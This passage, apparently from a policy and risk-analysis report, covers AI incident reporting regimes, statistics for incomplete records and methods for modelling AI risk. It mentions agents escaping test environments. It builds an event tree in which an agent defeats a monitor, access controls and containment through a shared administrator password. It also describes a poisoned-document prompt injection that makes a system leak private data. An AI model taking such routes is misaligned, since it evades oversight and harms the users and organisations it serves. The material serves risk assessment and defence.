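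Many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read. If a company had to write a root-cause analysis of every blocked attempt, its staff would either spend their days writing them or find reasons not to count most attempts.

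The NRC deals with a similar problem by screening out most event reports. An AI rule could go further by requiring different amounts of detail for different events. A company would report only a count of routine blocked attempts, write one description of each new way around a safeguard, and investigate fully only when few safeguards were left or the same method kept working. This would keep most of the information an analyst needs for a small fraction of the work.

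Such a rule needs a common scale of severity, which does not exist yet. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to establish their own severity scores and list the subject as an area for future work. Until they finish it, one company may rate an event as minor that another would rate as serious. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists an upcoming update to the agency's guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and further work on information sharing. Some delay is reasonable, because a poor scale would be hard to remove once written into law.

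More reports would still not give a failure rate, because that also requires data on exposure, such as the number of test runs. None of GovAI's seven recommendations is to collect this. Without it, a company that runs ten times as many tests as its rival and reports five times as many near misses will look worse, even though its near-miss rate is half as high. Developers already count their runs for billing and planning, so adding the total to a yearly report should take little extra work. The total may be commercially sensitive, but a regulator could keep it confidential and publish only rates.

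### Who might use a report against the company?

Hoefer worries that a candid report to the government about what failed and what the engineers knew could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. McGregor raised the same worry about companies' own records.

GovAI's safe harbour is one answer, but it is unclear how much protection companies need. Fischer and Presta argue that companies already bear no responsibility for most agent break-ins. The main US law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and when an agent acts by itself, it is hard to identify a person who did. This weakens the case for shielding companies from criminal charges, but not from civil claims, which were McGregor's main concern.

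A safe harbour also must not let companies escape blame just by filing a form. The law could copy the US rule on aviation investigations by protecting a company's analysis of the cause while leaving its logs open to discovery. It could also withhold protection if the company delayed telling the victim. Companies would dislike handing over their logs, and some might still choose not to report, so GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is better than writing the protection straight into law.

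### Industry influence

SAFE avoids much of the legal difficulty by staying voluntary and confidential. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members of an industry alliance drafted it. Participants would report security incidents and near misses, and joint reviews would examine everything from the model and its tools to the people supervising it. The reviews could produce tests and detection rules that other organisations could use immediately. Rules that software can apply are much easier to adopt than written advice.

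The objection is that companies would be running a scheme meant to expose their own mistakes. The Linux Foundation proposes independent governance, in which no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. This would stop one company from suppressing a report about itself, but the members could still agree to avoid a subject that was awkward for all of them. Some of the drafters also sell security products, so they may more readily notice failures that better detection would fix than failures that call for halting a test.

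The announcement cites NASA's reporting system as a model and describes it as designed to respond to "flight accidents", but NASA does not keep accident reports confidential. SAFE would do better to follow NASA's actual practice and leave the worst cases to a public investigator, since a confidential review is a poor substitute when someone has suffered serious harm.

Independent investigation has a similar problem. Critics cited by Johnson say that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident-response firms. Those firms would know more about intrusions but probably less about why a model behaved as it did, so an inquiry like the one into Hugging Face needs both kinds of organisation. It is more important to stop the company under investigation from choosing the dates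 and questions, as OpenAI did in July. Neither SB 53 nor the EU rules would have prevented that. Under the federal guidance, developers should work with independent auditors but may decline.

### Harms outside the frontier companies

Almost all these rules apply to a handful of companies that build the most advanced models. That is reasonable for catastrophic risks, but most failures in the public databases are of a different kind. SB 53 would not cover the bus that hit a wall in Toyooka, a scam that used a fake voice, or a chatbot that gave one person dangerous advice. A safe harbour for frontier developers would not help someone refused a loan by a faulty system.

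Article 73 is the broadest of the binding rules. An infringement of fundamental-rights obligations can trigger a report, so a case like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal might qualify if it happened after the high-risk rules took effect. But the provider first has to recognise the problem, and in that scandal families suffered for years before officials admitted the system was at fault.

CSET, the Georgetown think tank, has proposed a hybrid system that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Mandatory reporting would force companies to disclose serious harm. Voluntary reports would add near misses and problems nobody had anticipated, and citizens could report harm that a company had not noticed or would not admit. The three are useful together because each misses different incidents, and keeping separate lists could also make capture-recapture estimates possible.

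Citizens may not know that AI played a part in an incident, and an agency that accepts their reports could receive many that have little to do with AI. Checking them would take staff time and money, and companies would object to unverified accusations in a public database. Citizen reports still seem worth collecting for consumer products, because users are often the only witnesses. A public complaint line would be of little use for failures inside a laboratory, where an agency would probably learn more from confidential reports by employees.

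A common form would make the three kinds of report easier to combine. Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposal by Dixon and Frase for standard components: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. This would be a clear improvement on an 80-word description, but it has no separate component for safeguards or exposure, and a risk analyst would want both. NIST could add them under H.R. 9333, which would require it to develop the reporting framework for a programme covering AI flaws in every sector.

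### Choices that remain disputed

Wei and Heim's framework for designing a reporting system has seven parts: the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, which types of incident count, how far a danger must have progressed towards actual harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. The arguments over near misses and frontier models concern two of these parts, and governments have also made quite different choices on several of the others.

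In the EU, companies report incidents involving general-purpose models to the AI Office, which can also enforce the AI Act. California chose its emergency services office to receive reports, New York chose an office within its financial regulator, and the US federal agencies offered to take reports directly. NIST comes closest to NASA's role in aviation because it sets standards and does not punish anyone. Companies may therefore speak more freely to NIST, but it cannot demand answers from them, as the AI Office could when it found OpenAI's documents insufficient. A system with both an enforcer and a recipient that does not punish could work, as long as the law specifies when one may pass a report to the other.

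Voluntary disclosure produced the most detailed accounts of 2026, but it also left outsiders to discover the RubyGems campaign. Companies can stop volunteering whenever disclosure would hurt them, and the ones with the worst records have the least reason to start. Requiring companies to report at least the date, the system, what it did and which safeguard stopped it would establish that an event took place, and voluntary reports could then explain it.

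California's yearly summary will leave out names, but this gives companies limited anonymity because so few qualify as frontier developers. The first summary could also be empty if no event meets the threshold. Protecting individual employees is more practical than disguising a company. SB 53 already protects certain staff who warn about catastrophic dangers, but an engineer who reports a near miss in an ordinary test could easily fall outside that protection.

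The EU and state rules are weakest on what happens after a company reports an incident. GovAI would have regulators check that companies carry out their repair plans. But officials could end up supervising engineering decisions they don't understand, and a company might promise only small repairs to be sure of meeting its plan. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by asking for evidence that the failure no longer occurs and letting the company decide how to fix it. AI developers can often provide this evidence by rerunning the test.

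## What can be inferred from few or no recorded disasters?

Better reporting rules would produce more records of small failures, but disasters should stay rare regardless. An analyst may have one or two to work from, or none. A record this sparse can still support conclusions about risk if the analyst has some idea of how much activity it covers and how many events are missing from it.

### Why a count is not a rate

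Rearranging the earlier formula for a failure rate gives the number of events in a database:

recorded events = true failure rate × exposure × reporting rate

A rise in any of the three factors raises the count. The table shows an imaginary AI agent over two years. In that time, its maker halves the failure rate, customers use it ten times as much, and journalists take more interest in it.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
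|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 10 million |
| True failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 500 |
| Share recorded | 5% | 10% |
| Recorded failures | 5 | 50 |

The database shows ten times as many failures, although each task is now half as risky. The number of tasks that actually went wrong rose only fivefold, from 100 to 500. Someone deciding whether to use the agent needs the failure rate, and a regulator planning for the consequences needs the total number of failures. Neither can work out the figure they need from the 5 and 50 recorded failures alone. The count may also fall while the agent gets worse, if journalists lose interest.

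Something similar happened with collisions between aircraft and wildlife, most of which involve birds. According to FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025), reported strikes at airports certified for airline service rose from 12.70 per 100,000 takeoffs and landings in 2000 to 41.29 in 2024. These rates already account for growth in traffic. But the rate of strikes that damaged the aircraft rose only from 1.40 to 1.46, and the average weight of the birds in the reports fell from 0.76 kg to 0.27 kg. The FAA concludes that the industry is documenting more strikes by small birds that rarely do any damage. This makes sense, because damage to an aircraft is much harder to overlook than a small dead bird beside a runway.

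The flat damage rate combines two different trends. Populations of many large bird species grew over the period, but damaging strikes did not increase below 1,500 feet, where airport staff can drive birds away or make the land less attractive to them. Above that height, damaging strikes increased significantly. An analyst who looked only at the overall rate would have missed both the apparent success of the airport programmes and the growing danger at greater heights.

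AI databases could borrow this approach by separately tracking outcomes that are hard to overlook, such as deaths or large financial losses. A rise in those outcomes would be more worrying than a rise in total incidents, though the counts would still need to be divided by exposure.

### How complete is the bird-strike record?

The estimate Wei and Heim cite, that 91% of wildlife strikes were reported to the FAA, comes from a 2015 study by the biologist Richard Dolbeer. According to the FAA, it covers only commercial transport aircraft at certified airports between 2009 and 2013, and reporting is lower at the smaller airports that private aircraft use. Avionics Today (2015) reported a figure of 47% from Dolbeer's work for the same years, covering both commercial and general aviation airports. The difference in coverage may explain part of the gap, but an earlier study suggests that the method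 of estimation matters at least as much.

For that study, Dolbeer (2009), in *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1*, needed airports where the record was close to complete. He chose 27 that had run well-established wildlife programmes for at least five years, overseen by a biologist. From 2004 to 2008 these airports reported 29.23 strikes per 100,000 takeoffs and landings. The other 214 certified airports in the same states reported 6.50, and the 281 in the remaining states reported 7.11. Weighted by traffic, the average for all 522 was 11.29. If the 27 airports reported every strike, and if the true rate was the same everywhere, then the share of strikes reported nationally was

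11.29 / 29.23 ≈ 39%

The assumption of equal true strike rates is doubtful, because an airport with a serious bird problem has more reason to hire a biologist. Dolbeer's own figures support this doubt, since damaging strikes, which people are less likely to miss, were also 3.6 times as common at the 27 airports as at the others in their states. If all airports reported damage equally well, the 27 really did have 3.6 times as many strikes, and the same calculation would put national reporting at about 90% instead of 39%. The true figure is probably between the two, since small airports may also have failed to report some damage.

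Dolbeer also compared the FAA's database with an engine manufacturer's separate list of cases in which birds had gone into its engines. The FAA's database contained 128 of the manufacturer's 299 cases (43%) for 1990 to 1994, and 247 of 297 (83%) for 2004 to 2008. This is good evidence that reporting improved, but the reporting rate for all wildlife strikes is probably below 83%. A bird in an engine is hard to ignore, and an airline that tells the manufacturer may also be more likely to tell the FAA.

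Two reasonable methods gave reporting rates of 39% and 83% for the same five years, partly because they measured different kinds of strike. Estimates of an overall reporting rate for AI failures are likely to differ at least as much, because many of those failures are much less visible than strikes.

Dolbeer thought that a 39% reporting rate was enough to follow national trends and identify the most dangerous species, and he advised against making reports mandatory. AIN (2015) reports that his later study reached the same conclusion. He was right that a low reporting rate need not ruin a trend, but this holds only if the rate stays about the same. Earlier studies had put the rate at around 20% in the 1990s, so a doubling of reports could have come entirely from better reporting. The trend in damaging strikes is therefore more trustworthy than the trend in all reports. An AI database that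 receives 5% of failures every year would be better for spotting trends than one that receives 10% one year and 50% the next.

### Estimating what two databases both missed

AI has no equivalent of Dolbeer's 27 airports, so the overlap between databases is one of the few available clues to how much is missing. Suppose one database has 200 entries, another has 150, and 30 events appear in both. The earlier capture-recapture formula gives

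200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

events in all. The two databases together contain 320 different events, which leaves 680 in neither. Chance alone makes this estimate rough, with a 95% range of about 700 to 1,300.

The estimate is too low if both databases depend on the news, and the error can be large. Suppose another 4,000 failures never reached a journalist. Neither database could have included them, so the overlap would still be 30 and the estimate would still be 1,000, but the true total would be 5,000.

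Uneven coverage also lowers the estimate. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that databases built from news reports contain too many incidents involving large, English-speaking companies. Suppose half the entries in each database concern famous companies and half concern obscure ones, and that 25 of the 30 shared events involve the famous ones. Separate calculations give very different answers:

| | First database | Second database | Shared | Estimated total |
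|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous companies | 100 | 75 | 25 | 300 |
| Obscure companies | 100 | 75 | 5 | 1,500 |
| Sum | 200 | 150 | 30 | 1,800 |

Splitting the data raises the estimate from 1,000 to 1,800 without any new evidence. Five shared events are too few for a precise figure, but they show that most of the missing events probably involve companies that few journalists follow. Analysts should split the data this way whenever there are enough shared events.

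The method fails if one database copies another. Comparing the AIID with the MIT tracker, which takes all its incidents from the AIID, would give a total equal to the size of the AIID. An analyst who forgot where the data came from would conclude that nothing was missing. The estimate would be too high if two databases divided the work, for example with one covering security failures and the other injuries, because they would share few events.

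Even deciding which entries match is difficult. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* counted 905 entries in the AIAAIC Repository and 657 in the AIID in May 2024, and found that the two collect reports in similar ways but store them in different data fields. Mengesha and colleagues point out that both the AIID and the OECD monitor sometimes combine related events, so entries may not match one to one. If a researcher matched 300 entries between the AIAAIC Repository and the AIID, the estimated total would be about 2,000. If a stricter rule matched only 200, the estimate would be almost 3,000.

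An overlap estimate from news-based databases is therefore most useful as a rough minimum. If the estimate is several times the number of recorded events, the record is clearly incomplete. But an estimate only slightly above that number is weak evidence that the record is complete, because the two databases may miss the same kinds of events.

### What a record of no disasters can rule out

When no disasters have been recorded, dividing events by exposure gives an estimated rate of zero, which is not credible after a short trial. A more useful estimate is the highest rate that would not make the absence of disasters surprising.

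Suppose disasters happen independently at an average rate of *λ* per system-year, meaning one AI system running for one year. Over *T* system-years, the probability of having none is e^(−*λT*). An upper limit on *λ* is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−*λT*) = 0.05

*λT* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

*λ* ≈ 3 / *T*

If no disasters are recorded in *T* system-years, the 95% upper limit on the disaster rate is about 3/*T*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 system-years, that is 0.003 disasters per system-year. This assumes that every disaster is recorded. If only a fraction *r* would be, the limit becomes 3/(*rT*). With one disaster in ten recorded, the limit rises to 0.03 per system-year, or about one disaster every 33 system-years.

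A reporting rate of one in ten is too pessimistic for an obvious disaster, but plausible for a harm that is spread thinly or looks like an ordinary accident. An analyst may therefore need a different limit for each kind of disaster, even when the exposure is the same.

The limit is an upper bound, so the true rate could be far below 0.003, or even zero. But a small trial can prove little about the safety of a larger release. If a company ran 1,000 systems for a year without a disaster and then released 10,000, a rate of 0.003 would mean 30 disasters a year, which the trial could not rule out at the 95% level.

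A record with no disasters is stronger evidence against high estimates of the disaster rate than for low ones. If disasters happened once every 100 system-years, we would expect about ten in 1,000 system-years, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 20,000. A record with none would therefore mean that the estimate is almost certainly wrong, provided disasters are recorded. If they happened once every 1,000 system-years, the chance of seeing none would be 37%, so the same record would be little evidence for or against that rate. If only a tenth of disasters were recorded, even a rate of one in 100 could not be ruled out, because the expected number on record would fall from ten to one.

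US nuclear reactors show how the rule works with good data. They ran for 3,440 reactor-years from 1980 onwards without a core damage accident, and nobody could have hidden one. The upper limit on the accident rate is therefore 3/3,440, or about 0.0009 per reactor-year. That rules out the precursor programme's early estimate of 0.0023 for this period, but it cannot confirm the rates below 0.0001 that many plants' own models give. Confirming those from experience alone would take 30,000 accident-free reactor-years, about twice as many as the whole world had accumulated when Wheatley and colleagues counted them.

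The upper limit also depends on the starting date. The count of 3,440 begins just after Three Mile Island, which is fair only if the changes that followed made reactors safer. Including that accident would raise the limit by about half, because one event is consistent with a higher rate than none. The table gives the upper limits for small numbers of recorded disasters in 1,000 system-years.

| Recorded disasters | Limit if all reach the record | Limit if a tenth do |
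|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 a year | 0.03 a year |
| 1 | 0.0047 a year | 0.047 a year |
| 2 | 0.0063 a year | 0.063 a year |
| 3 | 0.0078 a year | 0.078 a year |

A first disaster therefore changes the upper limit less than one might expect. It changes the lower limit much more, from zero to a positive number, and gives investigators a real sequence of events to study.

### Why AI strains the rule of three

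The rule assumes a constant rate of disaster, but developers replace AI models every few months and change their tools and instructions even more often. Suppose the 1,000 system-years cover ten successive models with 100 each. If the older models' records are no evidence about the newest one, only 100 system-years count, and the limit rises from 0.003 to 0.03. Discarding all the earlier data is usually too strict, since successive models share training methods and safeguards. But a new model may be able to do things that earlier ones couldn't. Years without a disaster from chatbots that only produced text are poor evidence about an agent that can move money, even if the underlying models are similar.

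The rule of three also assumes that disasters are independent, but copies of one model can fail together. A company that runs 1,000 copies for a year counts 1,000 system-years, yet a faulty update or a newly discovered trick could affect every copy on the same day, just as one earthquake led to three meltdowns at Fukushima. For failures of that kind, the company's experience is closer to one year than to 1,000, and the rule of three gives no useful limit. The 1,000 system-years are a better measure for failures that arise separately in each copy, such as misreading one customer's request.

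The past is also a poor guide to the risk from attackers. A model may go a year without helping anyone carry out a major crime because it is hard to misuse, or because nobody capable has tried. Telling which is true requires knowing how many serious attempts were made, and that number is usually unknown. If someone finds a method that works and shares it, the rate of successful misuse could rise suddenly without any change to the model.

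*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models can fail in ways that hide the error in their output, and that it is hard to see how they reached a decision. A disaster that begins with such an error may be recorded under another cause, which lowers the reporting rate. The paper also notes that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can specify most of the ways a system could fail in advance. The rule of three doesn't require this, but the analyst still has to define what would count as a disaster before checking that none has occurred.

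The calculation is still useful, because an analyst can state the assumptions, compute the limit for the newest model alone and for all models together, and see whether the decision would change. If even the more favourable limit is too high to justify a release, the analyst does not need to settle which models' history counts. If the limit is low enough only when ten years of unlike systems are treated as one system, the record does not support the release, and the analyst needs other evidence, such as expert estimates or test results.

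### Do near misses predict disasters?

Near misses are much more common than disasters, so an analyst who has seen no disasters could still estimate their number by counting near misses and applying a standard ratio, but only if the ratio holds in the field being studied. The best-known ratio comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he proposed that for every workplace accident causing a major injury, 29 similar ones caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. At that ratio, 3,000 harmless accidents would imply about ten major injuries.

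Wei and Heim cite two hospital sources that differ by a factor of around 70 on how many harmless incidents occur for each harmful one. In the first, a study of reported safety incidents, less than 1% caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none, which is about four harmless incidents for each harmful one. The second is an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm.

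Differences in reporting could account for a gap that large, because a ratio calculated from reports depends partly on which incidents people report. Suppose a hospital's records contain 80 harmless incidents and 20 harmful ones, and staff report 5% of the harmless incidents and 90% of the harmful ones. The true numbers would then be about 1,600 and 22, a ratio of roughly 72 to 1 instead of the recorded 4 to 1.

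Bird strikes show the same effect over time. In 1995, 18% of reported strikes caused damage, or fewer than five harmless strikes for each damaging one. By 2024 the share had fallen to 4%, or 24 harmless strikes for each damaging one. Much of the change came from airports reporting more strikes by small birds. Applying the 1995 share to the 22,372 strikes reported in 2024 would have predicted about 4,000 damaging strikes, but the actual number was about 900.

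Even with better reporting, no single ratio of minor to catastrophic events would apply everywhere, because the two often have different causes. About 6% of reported bird strikes since 1990 caused damage, compared with 83% of deer strikes and, in 2024, 41% of Canada goose strikes. If an airport scared away all its swallows but not its geese, it would report far fewer harmless strikes but remain almost as dangerous as before. Likewise, a reactor operator could have eliminated every routine generator fault without learning how often a tsunami would flood all the generators at once.

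The same is likely to be true of AI. A company might remove thousands of invented citations from its chatbot's answers without making its agents any less likely to break out of a test. Wei and Heim write that near misses may be valuable for AI safety if AI incidents occur in similar proportions to those in other industries, but nobody yet has the data to check. CSET's annotators found 41 cases of harm and 15 near misses in the AIID. Applying the two hospital ratios to those 41 cases gives about 180 near misses with one ratio and 12,300 with the other.

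Wei and Heim also cite evidence that reducing near misses can reduce harm. That is plausible when near misses and harm have the same cause, as when a missing washer produces smoke on one flight and a fire on another. The two could also fall together because a well-managed company has fewer of both, in which case reducing near misses alone would not reduce harm. Treating the near-miss count as a target is especially risky, since the easiest way to reduce it is to stop reporting.

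Near misses are more informative when an analyst groups them by the disaster they could have led to. Suppose 3,000 agents tried to leave their test environments by the same route, and none caused a disaster. If each attempt was a fair and independent test of the remaining safeguards, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, on the chance of disaster per attempt. If 2,900 of the attempts were too weak to cause a disaster, only 100 count, and the limit rises to 3%. Scoring each attempt separately, as the NRC does with precursors, would be even better, but the records would have to name the safeguards that remained.

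## How can lessons from other industries be used to build AI risk scenarios?

To score a near miss, an analyst needs a scenario that shows which safeguards stood between the event and a disaster. Few people have worked out such scenarios for AI in detail, so analysts borrow from industries with longer incident records. Methods (such as event trees) and causal patterns (such as a warning that never reached other operators) transfer fairly well, but numbers (such as failure rates) usually don't.

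### Methods, patterns and numbers

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz argues that many uses of the analogy don't depend on close similarity between the two technologies. Nuclear history supplies concepts, shows which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Copying a nuclear rule or institution outright does require close similarity, and critics of the analogy say AI is too different because it is mostly software, private companies build it, and it has uses across the whole economy. Sometimes these differences are useful for designing policy. Inspectors can track uranium much more easily than copies of a program, so several of the works propose controlling AI chips rather than software.

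Hatz included only works that drew recommendations from the nuclear case, so the review is better evidence of how people use the analogy than of how often it misleads them. The works also concern policy, not calculating risk. Still, the same test is useful for risk analysis, because how similar the cases must be depends on what the analyst is borrowing.

Borrowing a method from another industry is justified if its assumptions hold for AI. The arithmetic of an event tree is the same for digital safeguards, such as passwords, as for physical ones, such as pumps, but the method assumes that someone can name the starting event, the safeguards and the order in which they act. These assumptions are reasonable for an agent trying to leave a test environment, but much less so for a harm that builds up slowly across society, such as labour market disruption.

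A causal pattern is worth borrowing if the mechanism behind it also exists in AI. The warnings at Babcock & Wilcox and OpenAI stalled before they reached the people who could act on them. Neither failure had much to do with the technology, and any large company can have the same problem. Hatz notes that one historical case can't show what would have happened otherwise, so a pattern that recurs in several industries deserves more weight. Even then, an analyst can use it to decide what to include in a scenario, but not to estimate how often it happens.

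Numbers borrowed from another industry need the closest match to AI, because the process that produced them and the unit of exposure both have to be similar. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites an FAA rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. For one aircraft flying continuously, that is once in about 114,000 years. If an AI developer adopted the same limit for catastrophic failures per hour of an agent's operation, a million copies running around the clock would reach a billion hours in 42 days, so the limit would allow almost nine catastrophes a year.

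Data on human performance is probably the safest to borrow. Tired staff may miss alarms about as often at an AI company as in a control room, if the alarms are equally frequent and clear. An analyst could start with a wide range of estimates from the older industry and replace it once the company has its own data.

### An event tree for an agent that exceeds its limits

Suppose an AI agent tries to do something it isn't permitted to do, such as copy files from another company's server. Three safeguards could prevent or limit the harm. A monitor should detect the attempt in time for staff to stop it. If that fails, access controls should block the action. If they fail too, the agent's isolated environment should contain the damage. The chances of failure below are invented.

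| Path | Calculation | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Staff detect and stop it | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Detection fails, blocking works | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Detection and blocking fail, containment works | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.019 |
| All three fail, causing serious harm | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.001 |

If agents exceeded their limits 1,000 times a year, the company could expect one serious harm a year. But this assumes that containment is just as reliable after blocking has failed. An agent might get past the access controls by finding an administrator's password, and the same password might open the isolated environment. If failed blocking raises the chance of failed containment from 0.05 to 0.5, the last path becomes

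0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01

or ten serious harms a year.

Testing each safeguard separately might not reveal the problem. Suppose containment always works when blocking would have worked, and fails half the time when blocking would have failed. A tester who tried containment on a representative mix of cases would find a failure rate of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, the same figure used for the lower estimate. To tell the two situations apart, the company has to test containment against agents that have already got past the access controls.

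The stalled-warning pattern borrowed from other industries also changes the tree, because detection requires both an alarm and a person who acts on it. The 0.2 chance that detection fails could come from a monitor that misses one attempt in ten and staff who fail to act on one alarm in nine. Even a perfect monitor would then cut the risk of serious harm by less than half, from 0.001 to about 0.00056. A company that drew detection as a single branch could spend its whole budget on the monitor and not notice that its on-call procedure was about as weak.

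### Where the scenarios and probabilities come from

An analyst building a real tree needs a way to choose scenarios and estimate the probabilities. Of three current methods for doing this, one covers many hazards roughly, another covers a few attacks in detail, and the third focuses on how the causes depend on each other.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, designed the broadest method. An assessor fills in a workbook by repeating these steps:

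1. Choose one aspect of the AI system from a structured list, which covers its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what its surroundings let it do (such as use the internet), and the parts of society it could affect.
2. Imagine that aspect at its highest plausible level, keep everything else the same, and ask what harm becomes possible.
3. Write out the causal path, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.
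4. Rate the severity on a six-level scale, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and place the likelihood in a band of odds.
5. Record the evidence, assumptions and doubts behind the ratings. If a team's ratings differ widely, its members compare their reasoning.

The workbook then combines the ratings into a report card. In one of the paper's example paths, a system can add outside documents to its own reference library. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the system stores it. Later, while answering a routine question, the system retrieves the instructions and forwards private data to the attacker.

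Assessors also have to consider harm from a system that does something too well, not only harm from errors. Engineering methods that look mainly for broken parts can miss this, since an agent that breaks into a server may be working perfectly. In the first steps, incident databases can suggest hazards the assessor might have missed, and past harms help with estimating severity. Test results are evidence of what the system can do. Assessors have to use their own judgement to connect this evidence into a scenario.

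Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". Wide risk bands reflect the uncertainty that comes with scarce data, but they limit what a company can learn. If a band spans a factor of ten, a new safeguard could halve the risk without changing the rating.

### A detailed model of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues' method covers fewer scenarios and puts numbers on each. For deliberate misuse, it estimates four factors:

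expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success causes $500,000 in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate to 3%, the expected damage would rise to $30 million. Separating the factors shows whether AI helps criminals attack more often or more effectively, and these problems need different defences.

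The method has six steps. Analysts first choose scenarios, each defined by an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Cybersecurity had 560 combinations, so the team selected a few based on history and plausibility. Next, analysts break each attack into steps that an expert could estimate. They then estimate the risk *without* AI, which is where incident data matter most, using past attack rates, case studies and incident reports.

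To check this baseline, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, who objected to all three. The test was clever, but it involved only one reviewer, and planted errors may be easier to notice than honest ones.

In the fourth step, the analysts choose capability tests that indicate how much an AI system could help. They considered using AI incident reports as well, but found them too scarce and too tied to older models. In the fifth step, experts translate the test results into changes in the four factors. For each of about five test tasks of increasing difficulty, the analysts ask them a question such as "If this is the hardest task an AI model can reliably do, how likely is a criminal group using the model to succeed at this step?" Each expert gives a best guess, a low value, a high value and a level of confidence. The experts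 estimate alone, discuss their reasons, and then revise their estimates. One risk model can take a month of part-time work.

Finally, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. After many repetitions, the spread of results shows how uncertain the estimate is. Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo simulation.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Nine cybersecurity experts went through the full procedure for one scenario. Because that took so much work, the team also had language models simulate experts, and one human expert reviewed the models' estimates of added risk.

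The AI systems of 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. This is less surprising given that the team had kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The two tests the team used measure hacking skill, not the ability to deceive people, so it had to extrapolate from hacking skill for its phishing estimates.

The language models' estimates are another reason for caution. They were close to the human experts' estimates for probabilities, but generally showed smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. They also expressed more certainty than the humans' estimates, especially about highly capable AI, where the humans disagreed most. The cyber study advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. The list of separate estimates may be its most useful product, because a critic can dispute one estimate without rejecting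 the whole model.

### Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian networks to judge when a risk is high enough to require action. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and arrows show which nodes influence others. In the agent example, an arrow would run from "blocking fails" to "containment fails".

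To build a Bayesian network, analysts first choose an outcome, such as losses above a certain amount, and a threshold for its probability. They draw the outcome and the causes and defences that affect it as nodes, then give each node a table of probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that influence it. Capability tests inform some of these probabilities, and experts estimate others. When new evidence arrives, the analysts update the network and check whether the outcome's probability has crossed the threshold. Crossing it could trigger an audit or a pause in releasing the AI model.

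The paper's case study is phishing, where AI can make messages more convincing and automate the attack but can also help defenders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that analysts see a 30% chance that criminals have an effective new AI tool. A sudden jump in successful attacks would have a 60% chance of occurring if they do, and 20% if they don't. If the jump occurs, the probability that they have the tool becomes

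(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56

A single well-documented event can therefore change an estimate considerably if analysts know how likely the event was under each explanation. If a press report omits the method of attack, they can do little better than guess those two likelihoods.

Modelling dependence requires many more estimates. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no influences needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues also point out that the arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop. This makes it hard to represent attackers and defences that adapt to each other.

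Murray and colleagues also use a simple Bayesian network to combine the steps of an attack, but they leave out many possible dependencies. For example, more criminals might attempt an attack once it becomes more likely to succeed, but their model does not link the number of criminals to the chance of success. The table shows where each method uses its evidence.

| Method | Incident data | Capability tests | Expert judgement |
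|---|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Suggest hazards and help rate severity | Show what the system can do | Writes the causal paths and chooses the bands |
| Murray and colleagues | Set the level of risk without AI | Indicate how much help AI could give | Converts test results into changes in risk |
| Bayesian networks | Update the estimates as events occur | Inform particular nodes | Fills in probabilities that data can't supply |

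For the agent example, an analyst could use the first method to find paths the tree missed, and a small Bayesian network to represent the shared password. The second method fits less well because there is no historical rate of AI agent escapes "without AI" to start from. It works well in cybersecurity because there are years of data on ordinary cybercrime, and few other AI risks have comparable data.

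### What 22 experts found wrong with the evidence

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Its co-authors include developers of all three methods, which makes their criticisms of the evidence more credible, but they are not neutral about whether risk modelling is worth pursuing.

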